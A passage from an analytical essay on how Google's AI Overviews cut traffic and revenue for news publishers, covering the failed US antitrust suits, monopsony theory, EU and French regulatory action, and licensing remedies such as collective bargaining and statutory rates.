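If English traffic had followed the German trend, it would also have kept 89.2% of its visits. It kept 84.3%, and 84.3 ÷ 89.2 is about 0.945, so English Wikipedia lost roughly 5.5% of its search traffic to something that didn't affect the German edition. A comparison with French articles gave a loss of 4.8%.

These results are compatible with the experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for fewer searches in 2024, so most visits in the sample had no competing overview. The Wikipedia design is weaker in one respect, because anything else that hurt English articles more than German ones after May 2024 would look like an effect of AI.

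Some sites have done far worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed the overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell 90%. Reddit may have gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in its communities after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit.

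### What the evidence means for the newspaper

A 30% loss is probably an overestimate for an average site. In the experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared, but they appeared on only about 42% of searches. Across all searches, that is roughly 16% fewer clicks. At that rate the newspaper would lose 320,000 visits and $2,560 a month. A site that mainly answers factual questions could easily lose 30% or more.

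On the other hand, $8 per thousand visits may be too low. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns between $8.99 and $30.81 in advertising per thousand page views. At the top of that range, and assuming one page view per visit, a 30% loss would cost the newspaper about $18,500 a month.

Lost subscriptions could matter even more. If one in 10,000 of the 600,000 missing visitors would have bought a $100 annual subscription, the newspaper would lose 60 subscribers and $6,000 in sales each month, on top of the lost advertising revenue.

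Google's main defense is that it still sends websites billions of clicks a day. It has also said that people who get AI Overviews search over 10% more for the kinds of query that show them. More searching could make up for fewer clicks per search, but if clicks per search fall by 38%, searches have to rise by 61% to keep total clicks the same (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61). With a 10% rise, total clicks still fall by about 32%. The people in the experiment didn't search more, though two weeks may be too short for their habits to change.

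### Why refusing costs the publisher more

In any negotiation, the side that loses less by walking away can hold out longer. If the newspaper left Google Search, it would lose $16,000 a month, while Google would lose $300. The newspaper can't easily replace Google either. In a lawsuit they lost in March, two local publishers alleged that Google supplied 95% of the search traffic to news sites. For one of the publishers, DuckDuckGo was the next largest source, with 0.17%.

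Opting out of only the AI features, as Google now allows, harms a newspaper much less than opting out of Search, but it doesn't bring back the missing readers. The AI Overview usually stays at the top of the page, citing other websites, and keeps taking clicks from the ordinary results below. The newspaper also loses its own links in the overview. That loss is small, since Agarwal and Sen found that links in AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks, but the newspaper gets little in return for it.

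Publishers would have more bargaining power if they acted together. Suppose ten outlets cover a council meeting. If one refuses to let Google use its report, Google still has nine others. If all ten refuse, Google can't answer questions about the meeting properly and has a reason to pay. But once nine have refused, the tenth can make its own deal and become Google's only source, so each outlet would prefer that the others refuse while it stays free to sell.

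The Brookings essay argues that publishers underestimate their leverage, because AI products get worse if nobody can afford to produce new reporting. That gives the whole news industry some power over Google in the long run, but a newspaper that needs $4,800 this month can't use it.

A licensing deal doesn't necessarily solve the traffic problem. According to Brookings, publishers with AI licensing deals at first got noticeably higher click-through rates from AI products than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost vanished, and click-through rates from AI products had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level. Publishers were also becoming more dependent on licensing fees from the companies whose products were taking their readers.

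### Three failed lawsuits

Some publishers have asked American courts to treat this imbalance as an abuse of monopoly power. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, dismissed three of these suits in 2026, before any trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so Mehta did not rule that Google treats publishers fairly.

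The plaintiffs in the first case were Helena World Chronicle, which publishes a 155-year-old Arkansas newspaper, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi (Tobitt, 2026, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*). Mehta rejected each of their main theories in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

The publishers first argued that they supplied Google's search engine with content and suffered from its monopoly. Suppliers can sometimes sue over this kind of harm, but only if they are the direct victims. For example, farmers can sue if three supermarkets agree to push down the price of milk. But they usually can't sue if they sell less milk because one supermarket illegally drove the others out of business, since the direct victims are shoppers and rival stores. Mehta decided that the publishers weren't direct victims either, because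 Google's monopoly reduced competition among search engines, while the publishers' losses were in the news business.

The publishers also described themselves as customers who bought search traffic with their articles. Mehta found no such purchase, because Google copies web pages without promising anything and publishers let it in the hope of getting clicks.

The publishers claimed that Google had monopolized online news, based on a market share of 66%. They calculated that share by counting every visit to Google, YouTube and Gemini as a visit to a news site, even if the visitor was watching an old music video. Mehta called this "utterly fanciful".

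Finally, they accused Google of tying, which means refusing to sell one product unless the customer also buys another. Mehta replied that the publishers didn't buy a second product, and that if anyone was buying news content, it was Google. He also didn't consider AI Overviews a separate product from Search.

Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media tried a different theory, reciprocal dealing, in which one company will deal with another only if it gets something in return. They argued that Google supplied search traffic only if it could use their content for AI. According to Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*, Google answered that neither company had shown even the agreement that such a claim requires.

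Mehta agreed on 30 September. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that the companies had an "expectation" of traffic but no agreement with Google. A further claim of attempted monopolization failed because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, according to 久遠 (2026) in the Japanese trade report *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. Montti (2026) notes in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* that Mehta accepted that publishers were suffering harm, but he didn't think these claims fitted the law.

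Oddly, Google is safer under this reasoning because it promises publishers nothing. Penske would have had a stronger case if Google had signed a contract with it that traded search traffic for AI rights.

### Google as a dominant buyer

Madhavi Singh thinks the publishers chose the wrong theory. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) starts from Google's power as a buyer, which economists call monopsony power. A buyer with enough of it can force suppliers to accept less than they would get in a competitive market.

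Singh divides what Google takes from publishers into content for its search index and content for AI. Other AI developers have to negotiate for the second kind because publishers can block their crawlers without losing search traffic. Google gets it for free because publishers need the search traffic they would lose by leaving its index. On Singh's account, publishers resemble the farmers who face a cartel of supermarkets, and a low price for their content is the direct result of Google's power.

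The theory fits publishers' complaint much better than the claim about a monopoly in online news. Mehta's remark that Google is the buyer also gives it some support. Singh wants the government to bring the case, which would help because federal antitrust agencies can demand documents before they sue and don't have to prove that they suffered an antitrust injury.

It still has several weak points. Mehta observed in the *Helena* case that Google's use of news doesn't stop Bing or DuckDuckGo from using the same articles, so a court may doubt that Google's behavior harms competition, even if it harms publishers. The government would also have to persuade a judge that Google "buys" pages when it pays nothing and promises nothing in return.

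Singh's description of the choice facing publishers was also partly out of date by October, because Google had begun letting them opt out of its AI search features and stay in its search index. The theory fits the two years before that better.

If courts decide that training on public pages is fair use, Google can argue that the competitive price is zero, because even a company with no market power could train on them for free. The theory is more promising for grounding, where the legal right to copy is less certain and a judge can use rivals' payments as a comparison.

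### Europe's broader rules

EU law forbids a dominant company to impose unfair prices or trading conditions, so the European Commission doesn't need to find the kind of agreement that was missing from Penske's case. It has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content under that law since 9 December 2025. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. But to decide what is "unfair", the Commission would have to choose among the three standards and defend its choice in court.

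Publishers' ability to bargain may depend heavily on whether the Commission considers Google's opt-out good enough. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). If it accepts the opt-out as a solution, publishers will have a right to refuse but no right to payment.

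France has become the main source of new complaints. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode there on 22 July 2026. Twenty days later, an alliance of French newspapers asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five other publisher groups sent the Commission evidence from the French launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

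The newspapers had reason to be hopeful because on 8 July, after a complaint from the same alliance, the French authority had ordered Meta to resume negotiating with publishers in good faith. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Meta had 15 days to hand over the data behind its payments. An order to negotiate doesn't guarantee a good price, and the data requirement may be more useful because publishers can't judge an offer without knowing how much the platform earns from their work.

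A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 addresses another kind of missing information: whether an AI developer used a protected work. A court would presume that it had if the evidence made this plausible, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Publishers would find it easier to show that Google had used their articles, but they would still have to argue about what the articles were worth.

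### The case for leaving prices alone

Google wants private deals to settle what publishers get, and there are good arguments for that. AI products change every few months, and nobody knows which uses of news will be valuable in 2028. Companies and publishers can revise private contracts as the products change, while a rate that a legislature sets in 2026 could soon be far too high or too low.

Publishers also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. A site like Reddit may gain from AI Overviews, while a travel blog may lose nearly everything. In private deals, a site that gains can give its content away for the exposure, and one that loses can charge for it.

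The market has also produced real money without any law. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have all agreed to pay publishers.

Compensation for lost traffic can also protect a worse product from a better one. Wikipedia didn't have to pay the encyclopedias it replaced. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that falling traffic doesn't by itself make society worse off, since people may get their answers faster. But the comparison with Wikipedia is limited, because Google's answers depend on the articles they replace, and Google will keep needing new ones.

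The market argument is strongest where publishers can refuse and several companies want to buy, as with access to a private archive. It is weakest for AI answers in Google Search, because one company controls about 90% of search and a publisher that refuses doesn't get its readers back. In that case, a low price may reflect Google's market position more than the value of the articles.

### Ways to strengthen publishers' position

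The remedies differ mainly in what happens when Google and a publisher can't agree.

| Remedy | Who sets the price | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deals | Google and each publisher | No deal, and Google uses whatever the law allows |
| Collective licensing | Google and a group of publishers | The group can withhold all its members' work |
| Regulator-backed bargaining | The two sides, under a deadline | An arbitrator or regulator decides |
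| Statutory payment | A government body | The official rate applies |

Collective licensing addresses the problem of the ten outlets, because the group accepts or refuses for all of them. It would also spare a small newspaper the cost of negotiating with Google. The music industry has done this for decades through organizations that license millions of songs at once and share out the fees.

In the United States, publishers who agree with each other on a price risk breaking antitrust law, which could also stop AI labs from agreeing to slow down. The two largest American music licensing organizations operate under antitrust settlements that let a federal court set a reasonable fee when negotiations fail. News publishers have no similar arrangement. Congress has considered but not passed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let them bargain jointly.

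Publishers can cooperate on technical standards with less legal risk. The SPUR coalition has developed one for telemetry, meaning automatic reports on how AI products use publishers' work. The standard won backing as part of an October campaign in which seven European and Canadian publisher associations asked their governments to support fairer conditions for the press. Such reports would give a licensing group the data it needs to divide its fees, but they wouldn't make Google pay any.

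Regulator-backed bargaining adds a penalty for refusing to deal. Under Australia's 2021 law, an arbitrator can choose between the two sides' final offers but can't pick a number in between, which gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. If a newspaper asks for $5,000 a month, Google offers $500 and the arbitrator thinks $2,000 is fair, Google wins because its offer is closer. If the newspaper had asked for $3,000, it would have won.

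The Australian threat led Google and Facebook to sign deals with many publishers. But a platform can avoid paying if it can do without news. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Brookings cites both countries as proof that legislatures can pass such laws, but this doesn't prove that the laws work. Britain's competition regulator could also impose fair payment terms on Google later, but it has started with the opt-out.

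The Brookings essay favors statutory licensing, in which AI companies may use everyone's work at an official rate and publishers can opt out to make their own deals. (The essay discloses that Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings.) This remedy would do the most for local and minority-language outlets, which get almost nothing from private deals. But the government would have to decide who counts as a publisher and how to divide the money without rewarding sites that only rewrite other outlets' stories.

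Another risk is that Google would withdraw a service rather than pay. After Spain made payment to publishers compulsory in 2014, Google closed Google News there for almost eight years, and researchers found that Spanish publishers lost traffic. Publishers might lose less if Google responded to a new law by dropping them from AI answers, since those answers send them few readers.

A statutory rate would also have to follow some standard of fairness. At half a cent per answer, the regional newspaper would receive $3,000 a month. That is ten times the most it could get in the competitive market, twice its share of the value, and $1,800 less than it lost.
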